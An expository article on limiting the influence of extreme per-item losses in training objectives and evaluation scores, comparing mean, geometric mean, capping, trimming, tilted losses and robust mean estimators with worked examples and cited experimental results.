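# Limiting the influence of extreme per-item losses in training objectives and robustness scores

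## Why one item can dominate an average loss

In machine learning, a loss function turns each answer of a model into a number, and the worse the answer, the larger the number. The item behind the answer can be a labelled image, a prompt, a question about a future event or a single token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The number for item i is its per-item loss, written L_i. Developers seldom look at thousands of such numbers one by one. They combine them into a single number, an aggregate, and the usual aggregate is the mean:

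mean loss = (L_1 + L_2 + … + L_n) / n

During training, this mean is the objective, which an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce. After training, it is a score for comparing models, either on ordinary test items or on inputs deliberately altered to test the model's robustness. The same function can serve both purposes. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) treat scoring rules, the formulas that grade a probability forecast against the outcome, both as a way to assess forecasters and as losses for fitting statistical models.

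Every item has the same weight in the mean, 1/n, but a loss of 20 adds as much to the total as a hundred losses of 0.2. If most losses are small and one is huge, the mean mostly reflects that one item. Taking the logarithm of each loss, capping it, or leaving out the largest losses can reduce this effect, but each changes what the average measures.

### Losses without an upper limit

Squared error, the standard loss for predicting a quantity, is the square of the difference between the prediction and the true value. An error of 10 gives a loss of 100, and an error of 100 gives a loss of 10,000. Suppose a clerk types a body temperature of 37.0 degrees as 370. A model that correctly predicts 37 then incurs a loss of 333 squared, or 110,889.

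For models that output probabilities, the standard loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), also called cross-entropy. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. This loss is also unbounded, though it grows much more slowly. The table compares it with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

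| Probability given to the correct answer | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.98 |
| one in a million | 13.8 | 1.00 |
| one in a billion | 20.7 | 1.00 |

Each further tenfold drop in the probability adds 2.30 to the NLL. At a probability of zero the loss is infinite, and so is any mean that includes it. The Brier score, by contrast, never exceeds 1, and it gives nearly the same score to a forecaster who gave the event a one-in-a-hundred chance and one who gave it a one-in-a-billion chance. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Good Judgement Open grades its participants by the Brier score and Metaculus by the logarithmic score, which is the NLL up to sign. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation of the scoringrules software package, points out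 that the ranking of competing forecasters generally depends on which score is used.

The logarithmic score can be infinite, but there are good reasons to keep it. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities she believes, and it is local if it depends only on the probability she gave to what happened. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) defends the logarithmic score because no other rule has both properties, and adds that its values translate directly into probabilities and bits of information. However, the score is sensitive to extreme losses on single items. Real World Data Science's *Choosing the right forecast* (2023) reports on work by Bolin and Wallin, who formally defined robustness for scoring rules and showed that in many cases the logarithmic score lacks it.

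### Two models and ten items

Suppose two models answer the same ten items, scored by NLL. Model A has a loss of 0.2 on nine of them, so it gave the correct answer a probability of about 82% each time. Its loss on the tenth is 20, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a billion. Model B has a loss of 0.3 on the same nine items (about 74%) and a loss of 2 on the tenth (about 14%).

| | Nine items | Tenth item | Mean | Share of the mean from the tenth item |
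|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 each | 20 | 2.18 | 92% |
| Model B | 0.3 each | 2 | 0.47 | 43% |

A's mean loss is more than four times B's, although A did better on nine of the ten items. The tenth item alone determines the ranking. A would have had the lower mean if its loss on that item had been below 2.9, which requires a probability of only about 5.5% on the correct answer.

The same arithmetic applies if the mean is a training objective. Raising A's performance on the nine ordinary items to perfection would lower its mean by 0.18. Lowering the loss on the tenth item from 20 to 18 would lower the mean by 0.2, and yet the probability of the correct answer would only go from two in a billion to fifteen in a billion. For any practical use the model would be as wrong as before. (How hard such an item pulls on the parameters depends on its gradient, which need not grow in step with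 the loss.)

### Where an extreme loss comes from

Nothing in the number 20 reveals what went wrong on the tenth item. It could have at least four quite different origins.

An item may have an extreme loss because its record is wrong. *Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1973), a survey of robust statistics, lists blunders in measuring, misplaced decimal points, copying errors and the accidental measurement of a member of some other population. The error rates it reports include about 10% "wild shots" in engineering data, 8 to 12% gross errors in a spot check of a clinic's medical data, and 5% certain plus 2% suspected errors in readings of seismograms. The usual range for industrial data was from under 1% to 20%, and a set of about 3,000 points with nothing visibly wrong was considered rather exceptional. Hampel concluded that 5 to 10% wrong values is the rule. The kinds of error carry over to the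 labels of a present-day training set, but the percentages do not, because his evidence is a handful of reports from colleagues, some of them oral, about measurements from half a century ago. Under NLL, a wrong label gives a good model a higher loss than a poor one. A model that gives 99.9% to the true answer has at most 0.1% left for the false label, so its loss on that item is at least 6.9.

An attacker may have planted the input. Someone who wants to spoil a training run or a score can look for the items that will produce the largest loss, whereas a clerk's typing errors aren't chosen for their effect on the loss. Statisticians came to this case fairly late. *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023), a lecture course, lists adversarial contamination under "modern perspectives", after the classical theory of Huber and Hampel.

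The item may also be genuine but rare, like a scan that shows a disease few patients have. Hampel gives the example of income. A few people earn enormous amounts, and an average income has to include them. He held that robust methods do not apply to such a case, and he could only advise taking great care with the tails of the distribution and otherwise to "hope and pray". He did think such cases were much rarer than people naively believe.

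Finally, the loss scale may exaggerate a small failure. A language model that expects the spelling "color" with near certainty can have an NLL of 20 on the token "colour", though no reader would call that a serious mistake. Units can have a similar effect. According to Real World Data Science, Bolin and Wallin built a scaled version of the continuous ranked probability score, a popular forecasting score, because the original depends on the scale of the quantity forecast.

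For an average, an outlier is an item from outside the population the average is meant to describe. A mislabelled image is an outlier, and so is a planted input, unless the average is meant to describe behaviour under attack. The patient with the rare disease and the word "colour" are not outliers, however large their losses. Whether it is sound to limit an extreme loss therefore depends on telling these origins apart. Giving a wrong label less weight brings the mean closer to the truth about the model, but doing the same to a rare disease hides a failure from the people who will rely on the score. When the origin is unclear, the old habit of discarding extreme items before averaging is a poor answer. Hampel preferred to set them aside and treat them separately.

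### Contamination, influence and breakdown

For data in which some items do not belong, statisticians have a standard model. Stigler (2010) recounts how John Tukey argued, in a paper of 1960, that contaminated distributions were the most important departure from the normal distribution (the bell curve) to study, and how Peter Huber took up the challenge during a fellowship at Berkeley in 1962–63 and published his theory in 1964. Huber's contamination model is a mixture:

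data = (1 − ε) × clean distribution + ε × arbitrary distribution

An item is good with probability 1 − ε, and with a small probability ε, called the contamination fraction, it can be anything at all. This model's strength is that it requires no assumptions about the contaminated items.

If a fraction ε of the items are contaminating, with a mean loss of h, and the clean items have a mean loss of m, the overall mean is (1 − ε)m + εh. If we treat Model A's tenth item as an outlier for now, then ε = 0.1, m = 0.2 and h = 20, and the mean is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.18. Because h has no upper limit, the mean can be arbitrarily large for any positive ε. More data does not help if ε stays the same. If one item in a hundred has a loss of 20 and the rest have losses of 0.2, the mean is close to 0.4, double the clean value, whether there are a thousand items or a billion. By contrast, a single loss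 of 20 among ten thousand losses of 0.2 raises the mean only to 0.202.

Even mild contamination can make the mean inefficient. Tukey mixed standard normal data with a fraction ε of normal data that had the same centre and three times the spread. At ε = 0.1, Hampel reports, the efficiency of the mean falls to about 70%, meaning that the best available method would get the same precision from about 70 observations as the mean gets from 100. Measures based on squares lose efficiency at lower levels of contamination. For strictly normal data, the standard deviation is the better measure of spread, and the mean absolute deviation is only 88% as efficient. In Tukey's mixture, a contamination fraction of 0.0018, fewer than two items in a thousand, is enough to make the mean absolute deviation the more efficient of the two. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey’s Contributions to Robust Statistics*, considers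 Tukey's decisive insight to be that the practical worry is departures from the assumptions that people can barely detect, since they will notice gross ones.

Frank Hampel introduced the two measures that people still use to describe how an aggregate responds to bad items. One is the influence function, which he called the influence curve. It is the change in the aggregate when a tiny share ε of items with value x is added, divided by ε. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, describes it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Adding these items changes the mean from m to (1 − ε)m + εx. The difference is ε(x − m), so the influence is x − m. An item's influence on the mean therefore grows linearly with its distance from the mean, without limit. Tukey's sensitivity curve is a version for actual samples. It is the change in the aggregate from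 adding one observation, multiplied by the new number of observations. For Model A, adding the tenth item raises the mean from 0.2 to 2.18, and ten times that change is 19.8, which equals x − m for x = 20 and m = 0.2.

Unlike the mean, the median (the middle value after sorting) shifts by the same amount whether an added item lies just beyond the middle values or a million units away. Hampel's survey includes a small real dataset of ten differences between two sleeping drugs in the extra sleep they produced. Textbooks had copied it for decades as an example of normally distributed data. Nine of the differences lie between 0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. The ten values have a mean of 1.58 and a median of 1.30. Without the largest, the mean is 1.24. If a misplaced decimal point had turned 4.6 into 46, the mean would have risen to 5.72 and the median would have stayed at 1.30.

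Hampel's other measure, the breakdown point, is the smallest share of items that, changed at will, can push an aggregate arbitrarily far and so make it worthless. The influence function describes the effect of a very small contamination. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of “Breakdown and Groups” by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalls that he introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 thesis to find out how far from the clean model one could trust calculations based on influence. His rule of thumb is that these calculations are very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it.

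Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, formally define the breakdown point for a sample of n items as k/n, where k is the smallest number of items that must be replaced to make the aggregate arbitrarily large in magnitude. For the mean, k is 1, so the breakdown point is 1/n, which tends to zero as the sample grows. For the median, k is half the items, rounded up, which is five out of ten or six out of eleven. Some authors instead use the largest share of items that can be replaced while the aggregate stays bounded. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, follows that convention, which gives a breakdown point of exactly 0 for the mean and 4/10 for the median of ten items.

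An aggregate that shifts by the same amount as the data when every value shifts equally cannot withstand arbitrary changes to more values than the median can. Suppose a million is added to five of ten values. The resulting data set differs in five values from the original, and also in five values from a data set in which all ten are a million higher. An aggregate that withstood any five changes would have to give a result close to its results for both of those data sets, but those two results are a million apart.

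A high breakdown point does not by itself make a measure good, though. Huber considered uncritical insistence on a value near 50% just as foolish as uncritical use of a procedure with a value below 5%. In an extreme example from the MIT notes, the smallest absolute value in a sample stays bounded until someone changes every item. A score equal to a model's smallest loss would therefore be almost impossible to make arbitrarily large, but it would describe only the model's best answer.

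## Compressing, capping and trimming compared

The aggregates that people use in place of the mean treat a large loss in quite different ways.

### The formulas and the two models

To compress losses is to apply an increasing function that gradually flattens out, and then to average. The usual function is the logarithm:

mean log loss = (log L_1 + log L_2 + … + log L_n) / n

Exponentiating the average of the logarithms of the losses gives their geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of all n losses, which is on the same scale as the losses. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, many people average log(1 + L) instead, which is zero when the loss L is zero.

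The arithmetic and the geometric mean belong to one family, the power means. A power mean raises each loss to a power p, averages, and takes the p-th root:

power mean = ((L_1^p + L_2^p + … + L_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

This is the ordinary mean at p = 1, and it moves gradually toward the geometric mean as p approaches 0.

Capping replaces every loss above a limit c with c. The limit can be a fixed number or a quantile of the losses, such as the value that 90% of them do not exceed. Statisticians call capping at a quantile Winsorizing, after the biostatistician Charles Winsor. They usually do it at both ends of a sample, but only the upper end matters for losses here. An upper-trimmed mean drops the k largest losses and averages the remaining n − k. The median is the extreme case of trimming, in which only the middle one or two losses remain after equal numbers are dropped from both ends.

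The last candidate is the tilted loss. It averages exponentials of the losses and then takes a logarithm:

tilted loss = (1/t) × log((e^(tL_1) + e^(tL_2) + … + e^(tL_n)) / n)

With a negative t, the exponential of a very large loss is nearly zero, so the loss adds almost nothing to the sum.

The table shows the results of applying all of these to the two models from before. Model A has nine losses of 0.2 and one of 20, and Model B has nine of 0.3 and one of 2. Only comparisons within a row make sense, because the rows are on different scales.

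| Aggregate | Model A | Model B | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.18 | 0.47 | B |
| Power mean, p = 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.40 | B |
| Mean of log(1 + L) | 0.47 | 0.35 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.32 | 0.36 | A |
| Mean of losses capped at 1 | 0.28 | 0.37 | A |
| Mean after capping the largest tenth at the next largest loss | 0.20 | 0.30 | A |
| Mean without the largest tenth | 0.20 | 0.30 | A |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.30 | A |
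| Tilted loss, t = −1 | 0.31 | 0.39 | A |

Each model's ten losses are the same in every row, so differences in ranking between rows come only from the choice of aggregate. Changing the setting within an aggregate can also change the ranking. With a fixed cap, A looks better if the cap is below 2.9, and B looks better if it is higher. The ranking changes at a p of about 0.14 with a power mean and at a t of about −0.48 with a tilted loss. Someone who chose the setting after seeing the losses could therefore choose which model ranked higher.

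### A slower increase is still unlimited

The logarithm and the cap both gave A the lower score, but they affect the tenth item differently. Suppose A's tenth loss grows from 20 to 2,000 and then to 2 million. An NLL will not get that large in practice, but a squared error can (the mistyped body temperature gave a loss of 110,889).

| A's tenth loss | 20 | 2,000 | 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.18 | 200.18 | 200,000.18 |
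| Mean of log(1 + L) | 0.47 | 0.92 | 1.61 |
| Geometric mean | 0.32 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Losses capped at 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Largest tenth trimmed | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Tilted loss, t = −1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The geometric mean rises slowly but without limit as the tenth loss grows. When that loss reaches 77, A's geometric mean overtakes B's, and the tenth item again determines the ranking. With log(1 + L), this already happens at 5.2.

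Influence functions express the same difference. The influence of an added item with loss x on the mean log loss is log x minus the current mean log loss, which has no upper limit. On a mean with a cap, the influence is min(x, c) minus the current capped mean, so it can't exceed c. For a tilted loss with negative t and current value R, differentiating the formula gives

influence = (1 − e^(t(x − R))) / |t|

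As x grows, the exponential approaches zero and the influence levels off at 1/|t|. A tilt of −1 therefore works like a soft cap. However large its loss, an item can't influence the tilted loss more than an item one unit above the average influences an ordinary mean.

A single item can make the geometric mean or the mean of log(1 + L) arbitrarily large, so they resist breakdown no better than the ordinary mean. Out of ten items, it takes two to do this to a mean whose largest tenth is trimmed or Winsorized, five for the median, and all ten for the tilted loss. A mean with a fixed cap can never exceed the cap, although enough bad items can raise it to the cap.

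The logarithm often works better than this suggests. Doubling the geometric mean of ten losses by changing one item requires multiplying that item's loss by 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024. With a thousand items, the factor is about 10 to the power of 301. If one item in a hundred has a loss of 20 and the rest have losses of 0.2, the arithmetic mean is double its clean value, but the geometric mean rises by less than 5%. Compression may well be enough for ordinary errors in large samples, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on one item's influence, and someone who can make an error as large as they like can exploit that.

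### The logarithm near zero

Compression can also give very small losses too much influence. Take nine losses of 1 and one of 0.000001. The arithmetic mean is 0.90, but the geometric mean is only 0.25. The smallest loss lowers the geometric mean so much that a model that did poorly on nine items looks rather good. NLLs this small are common, because a language model completing a fixed phrase can easily give the right token a probability of 99.9999%. If that probability rises from 99.9% to 99.9999% on one item out of ten, the loss on that item falls by a factor of a thousand and the model's geometric mean halves.

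Power means with a negative p are even more sensitive to very small losses. At p = −1 the power mean is the harmonic mean, n divided by the sum of the reciprocals 1/L. It limits the influence of huge losses, since their reciprocals are close to zero. But for nine losses of 1 and one of 0.000001, it is about 0.00001.

A geometric-mean objective has the same effect in training. The gradient of log L is the gradient of L divided by L, so each item's gradient has weight 1/(nL), which is very large when the loss is near zero. For NLL, the gradient of L shrinks at about the same rate as L, so the two effects cancel and solved items continue to influence the parameters. An item with a loss of 20 has a twentieth of its usual influence.

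If one loss is exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others are. De la Cruz and Kreft (2018), in *Geometric mean extension for data sets with zeros*, review ways around this. The common one is to add 1 to every value, take the geometric mean, and subtract 1, which is the same as averaging log(1 + L) and converting the result back to the original scale. Researchers in epidemiology, pharmacology and marine ecology use it. For the ten losses above, it gives a sensible 0.87. De la Cruz and Kreft object that the 1 is arbitrary. Even for data without zeros, the result differs from the ordinary geometric mean by an amount that depends on the size of the values relative to 1.

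This arbitrary constant can change which of Models A and B ranks higher. Adding 0.15 before taking logarithms leaves A ahead, but adding 0.16 puts B ahead. De la Cruz and Kreft propose the largest constant that changes the geometric mean of the positive values by less than a chosen tolerance. Because this constant depends on the data set, they use the smallest one when comparing several data sets. They concede that this is not a universal solution.

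For models that output probabilities, NLL is already the logarithm of 1/probability, so taking the logarithm of NLL compresses 1/probability a second time. The mean NLL is minus the logarithm of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct answers. Perplexity, the standard score for language models, is the exponential of the mean NLL, and hence the geometric mean of the values of 1/probability. Model A has a perplexity of 8.8 and Model B has one of 1.6. For A's tenth item, 1/probability is about 485 million. Even with the first compression, both mean NLL and perplexity are unbounded. The extreme NLL is another case of the near-zero fault, because one probability close to zero drags down the geometric mean of all ten.

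### When a geometric mean is the right average

Computer engineers have argued for decades about whether to use geometric means, and their argument is directly relevant to losses. They measure a computer's speed by timing it on a set of benchmark programs, often dividing each time by a reference machine's time on the same program. In *How not to lie with statistics*, Fleming and Wallace (1986) argued that the arithmetic mean of these ratios leads to mistaken conclusions and that the geometric mean avoids them.

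Figures from their article, which Smith (1988) reprinted in his reply, *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, show the problem. Processor X takes 20 and 40 units of time for two programs, and Processor Y takes 10 and 80. Relative to X, Y's times are 0.5 and 2, with an arithmetic mean of 1.25, so Y seems to be 25% slower. Relative to Y, X's times are 2 and 0.5, which also have a mean of 1.25, so X seems to be 25% slower. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, explains that the geometric mean of ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means, so it doesn't matter which machine is the reference.

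Smith objected that this consistency is worth little if the answer is wrong, and he called the geometric mean "consistently wrong". Time is what counts, and X finishes both programs in 60 units, while Y takes 90. With the weights from the original article (0.6 for one program and 0.4 for the other), the weighted arithmetic mean is 28 for X, 38 for Y and 32 for a third processor, Z. The weighted geometric means are 26.4, 23.0 and 30.3, so Y goes from slowest to fastest. Smith proposed adding up the times first and then dividing by the reference machine's total.

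Another of his examples shows that a logarithm can hide large differences in total time when items differ by orders of magnitude. Two programs of equal size take one computer 1 and 1,000 seconds, another 10 and 100 seconds, and a third 20 seconds each. The totals are 1,001, 110 and 40 seconds. The arithmetic mean of the speeds, in operations per second, rates the first computer roughly ten times as fast as the others. The geometric mean rates the first two as equal, although the first takes nine times as long in total. Only the harmonic mean agrees with the total times, because it equals total operations divided by total time.

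Fourteen years after Smith's paper, John, in *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance*, found researchers still unclear about which mean to use. Mashey (2005), in *Summarizing performance is no mean feat*, called the dispute a "war of means" and traced part of the confusion to two different tasks, working out how long a known workload will take and describing how machines compare on programs in general. For a known workload, Smith's argument seems to me unanswerable on its own terms, but it assumes that the benchmark times can be added and that their total measures something real.

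The same distinction applies to per-item losses. Some have a meaningful total, such as the cost in money of wrong forecasts, the minutes of delay that a routing model causes, or the NLLs of the tokens in a text, which sum to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole text. For such losses, a geometric mean does not measure the quantity of interest. If the ten items are instead squared errors on ten unrelated tasks, one in degrees and another in dollars, their sum is meaningless. Expressing the prices in thousands of dollars could change which of two models has the lower mean loss, but not which has the lower geometric mean, because the new unit multiplies both models' geometric means by the same factor. The geometric mean is still sensitive to losses near zero, so tasks that one model solves almost perfectly require some care.

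### Tilted losses

A tilted loss limits large losses without the abrupt edge of a cap or a trim. The formula is old: statisticians, information theorists and researchers in optimization have long used versions of it. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, proposed it as a general training objective, and they extended the theory in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021). ("Empirical risk" is the technical name for the mean loss on the training data.)

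The parameter t, called the tilt, moves the aggregate smoothly from the smallest loss through the mean to the largest. The tilted loss never decreases as t rises. For our two models it takes these values:

| t | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| toward −∞ (smallest loss) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| −2 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| −1 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| −0.1 | 1.10 | 0.46 |
| toward 0 (mean) | 2.18 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 17.70 | 0.67 |
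| toward +∞ (largest loss) | 20 | 2 |

Positive tilts emphasize the worst items, like CVaR, the mean loss over the worst share of items. CVaR only covers the range from the mean to the maximum, but a negative tilt reduces the worst items' influence. Li and colleagues show that a negative tilt approximates minimizing a chosen quantile of the losses, such as the median. Quantiles are awkward training objectives because they have kinks, whereas the tilted loss is smooth.

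In training, the tilt changes the gradient weights. Under the mean each item has the weight 1/n, and under a tilted loss it has

gradient weight of item i = e^(tL_i) / (e^(tL_1) + … + e^(tL_n))

At t = −1, the tenth item of Model B has a weight of 2.0% instead of 10%, and each of the other nine has 10.9%. The tenth item of Model A has a weight of about three in ten billion, which effectively removes it without the algorithm having to classify it as an outlier.

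If the losses are NLLs, the exponential of minus each loss is the probability of the correct answer, so the tilted loss at t = −1 is minus the logarithm of the arithmetic mean of these probabilities. That mean is 0.74 for A and 0.68 for B. Moving t from 0 to −1 thus replaces the geometric mean of the probabilities with the arithmetic mean, in which a probability of two in a billion has almost the same effect as zero.

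The tilted loss is smooth, but with a negative t it can have several local minima, even if each item's loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with one lowest point). Li and colleagues therefore start from t = 0 and lower t gradually. In all their experiments, training took at most about twice as many iterations as with the mean.

#### Regression and classification tests

In their main regression test, Li and colleagues trained linear models to predict the biological activity of chemical compounds, after replacing the target values of 20%, 40% or 80% of the training examples with random numbers. They measured root mean squared error on clean test data. The comparison included absolute error, the Huber loss (squared for small errors and linear for large ones), and consistent robust regression, which was designed for corrupted targets. An "oracle" trained only on the uncorrupted examples gives the best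 result to hope for.

| Training objective | 20% corrupted | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 1.87 | 2.83 | 4.74 |
| Absolute error | 1.15 | 1.70 | 4.78 |
| Huber loss | 1.16 | 1.78 | 4.74 |
| Consistent robust regression | 1.10 | 1.51 | 4.07 |
| Tilted loss, t = −2 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.68 |
| Oracle | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.04 |

At 20% corruption, all the robust methods do about equally well. Above that, the tilted loss does better than the others. Absolute error and the Huber loss only slow the growth of a large error's effect, while the tilted loss puts a limit on it.

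The difference is even clearer in a test with rarer but larger errors. Li and colleagues took 100 training examples from a data set of Californian house prices and, in 5 of them, multiplied the inputs by 100 and the target by 10,000. The test error of ordinary regression rose from 0.77 to 239. It was 163 with the Huber loss, 139 with absolute error and only 0.75 with the tilted loss.

The gains in image classification were smaller. Li and colleagues trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after randomly changing a share of the labels. At 40% noise, accuracy was 71.9% with the mean loss, 76.8% with the tilted loss and 82.0% for the oracle. At 80% noise, the figures were 28.4%, 45.5% and 79.2%, so most of the gap to the oracle remained. At 20% noise, generalized cross-entropy, an alternative to NLL designed for wrong labels, reached 80.5%, slightly better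 than the tilted loss at 79.5%.

Tilting whole groups of items worked better where the errors came in groups. In a simulation with 100 annotators, 20 of whom were always right and 80 of whom chose labels at random, Li and colleagues applied the tilt to each annotator's mean loss. The model reached 82.5% accuracy, as good as discarding all the random labels. Two tilts with opposite signs can also be combined. On a data set about HIV-1 with one rare example for every 20 common ones and 30% of the labels reshuffled, a tilt of −2 on single examples and +50 on classes raised accuracy on the rare class from 24% to 78%. Combining tilts can thus reduce the influence of wrong labels without reducing that of a rare class, provided that the training data include each example's class and most of those labels are right.

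All of these errors were random. When Li and colleagues instead arranged 40% or 80% of the points in an artificial data set to form a pattern of their own, the tilted model fitted those points and had a high error on the clean ones. A negative tilt gives more weight to the items the model already fits well, which may not be the clean ones.

#### Choosing the tilt

For positive tilts, Li and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 200 and chose among them using validation data held back from training. For negative tilts, they found in early regression tests that the exact value made little difference, so they used −2 throughout. But the effect of −2 depends on the scale of the losses. If all losses double, for instance because of a change of unit, the tilt has to be −1 to have the same effect. Validation data are also less helpful for choosing a negative tilt, because they may contain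 the same errors as the training data.

Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, derive a value for the tilt t from theory. They prove an upper bound on the gap between the tilted loss on the training data and the true mean loss on clean data. With plenty of data, two parts of the bound remain. The first is the distortion from the tilt itself, since a negative tilt gives a value below the mean even on clean data. This part is proportional to |t| if the losses have a finite second moment (the average of their squares). The second is the effect of contamination, which is proportional to the distance between the clean and contaminated distributions. A stronger tilt reduces this effect, up to a point. Aminian and colleagues choose the t that minimizes the sum of the two parts. If the tails are heavy but there is no contamination, their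 theory allows a tilt that shrinks toward zero in proportion to 1/√n as the number of training examples n grows.

They tested the formula on logistic regression, a simple classification method, using 1,000 training examples plus outliers equal to 0.1% to 70% of that number. With normally distributed outliers at 35%, the loss on clean data was 0.30 after training on the mean loss, 0.20 with the formula's tilt and 0.16 with the best tilt found by search. With outliers from a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, tilting could improve little because even training on the mean loss gave losses of 0.03 or less. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

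In the tests with normally distributed outliers, the best tilt ranged from −0.5 to −3.9, so the fixed value of −2 was at least the right order of magnitude. The theory predicts a stronger tilt for stronger contamination, but in the search the best tilt was strongest at 35% outliers and weaker at 52.5% and 70%. The formula also depends on how far the contaminated distribution lies from the clean one and on how large the losses are under each. A developer with only the contaminated data would have to estimate these quantities before using the formula.

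## What a robust average estimates

People cap, trim and compress losses for two purposes. One is to estimate a model's mean loss over all the items it could face, when a few huge but legitimate losses may make the sample mean unreliable. The other is to replace the mean with a different target, such as the loss on a typical item. The same formula can serve both purposes, but as the sample grows, an estimate of the mean must approach the mean, whereas a replacement settles on some other value.

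### How far a sample mean can stray

For n independent losses with standard deviation σ, Chebyshev's inequality limits the error of the sample mean. Except with a failure probability of δ,

error of the sample mean ≤ σ × √(1/(nδ))

With 1,000 losses and δ = 0.001, the limit is 1σ. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) explain in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* that a much smaller limit cannot hold for every distribution with a finite variance. Suppose one loss in a million is 1,000 and the others are 0, so the true mean is 0.001 and σ is 1. About one in a thousand samples of 1,000 losses contains one of the large losses, and the mean of that sample is 1, which is too high by almost σ.

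If the losses are normally distributed, the error at the same δ is only about 0.10σ. By the central limit theorem, the sample mean behaves like this for any distribution with a finite variance once n is large enough, but the theorem doesn't specify how large. For heavy-tailed losses, where very large values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution, the required n can be enormous. No estimator has a lower worst-case mean squared error than the sample mean. According to *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (2010), this may be why nobody had noticed how much the sample mean's rare large errors could be reduced.

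Better estimators bring the error down to the order of σ√(log(1/δ)/n). Statisticians call this rate sub-Gaussian because it matches the behaviour of normal data. It replaces 1/δ with its logarithm, so the error grows only slightly when the failure probability δ is made much smaller. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that no estimator can improve on this order. Their proof uses two distributions that nearly always produce 0. Very rarely, one produces a value c and the other produces −c. A sample of only zeros could have come from either distribution, so any estimate must be wrong for at least one of them.

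### Three estimators with stronger guarantees

The simplest of these estimators is the median-of-means. It splits the losses at random into k blocks of equal size, takes the mean of each block, and returns the median of these k means. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block mean has at least a 75% chance of lying within two of its own standard deviations of the true mean. The median can be further off than that only if at least half the block means are, which has probability at most e^(−k/8). For a failure probability of δ = 0.001, Lugosi and Mendelson's formula k = 8 log(1/δ) gives 56 blocks, of about 18 losses each if n is 1,000. In the example above, the single loss of 1,000 changes only one of the 56 block means, so the median stays at 0.

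Catoni's estimator, which comes from *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, uses a function that compresses large deviations:

φ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0, and φ(x) = −φ(−x) for x < 0

The estimate is the number m that solves

φ(α(L_1 − m)) + φ(α(L_2 − m)) + … + φ(α(L_n − m)) = 0

If φ(x) were x, the solution would be the sample mean. Near zero, φ(x) is almost equal to x, so ordinary losses count almost in full. The parameter α determines where the compression begins, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 1,000 losses, σ = 1 and δ = 0.001, α is about 0.12, and a loss 1,000 units above m counts as much as a loss about 75 units above m would in an ordinary mean. With a million losses, it counts as about 660 units. Like the plain logarithm, φ has no upper limit. *ℓ1-regression with Heavy-tailed Distributions* (Zhang and Zhou, 2018) describes a variant that stays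 at log 2 for every x above 1, which caps the influence of large losses.

The trimmed mean can do the same if the trimmed share shrinks as the sample grows. In *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025) remove the k smallest and k largest values, where k is log(4/δ) rounded up. For δ = 0.001, they remove nine losses from each end, whether the sample has a thousand losses or a million. *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage* (2025) places this estimator in a wider family of estimators that start from a rough estimate, such as the median, and reduce the weight of values far from it.

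The table gives the largest error that the theorems allow with 1,000 losses, in units of σ.

| Failure probability δ | Sample mean | Median-of-means | Catoni's estimator | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 1.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 1.44 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 1.63 |
| one in a million | 31.6 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 2.07 |

At δ = 0.05, the sample mean has a better guarantee than the median-of-means. The robust estimators are most useful when someone needs near certainty, or estimates so many means that some of them will have a one-in-a-thousand large error. The trimmed mean's poor figures are due more to loose constants in a proof than to its actual performance. Under stronger assumptions, Oliveira and colleagues prove a bound that would come to about 0.13σ at δ = 0.001, but they concede that the constants in its conditions are too large for practical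 use.

Each estimator requires the user to choose δ in advance, and a different δ gives a different estimate from the same data. Lugosi and Mendelson report that this is unavoidable if the variance is known only to be finite. Catoni's estimator, unlike the median-of-means, also needs an upper bound on the variance. Choosing α without reference to δ weakens the guarantee at δ = 0.001 from 0.12σ to about 0.27σ. The median-of-means still has a guarantee when the variance is infinite, but its error shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

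### Rising and fixed caps

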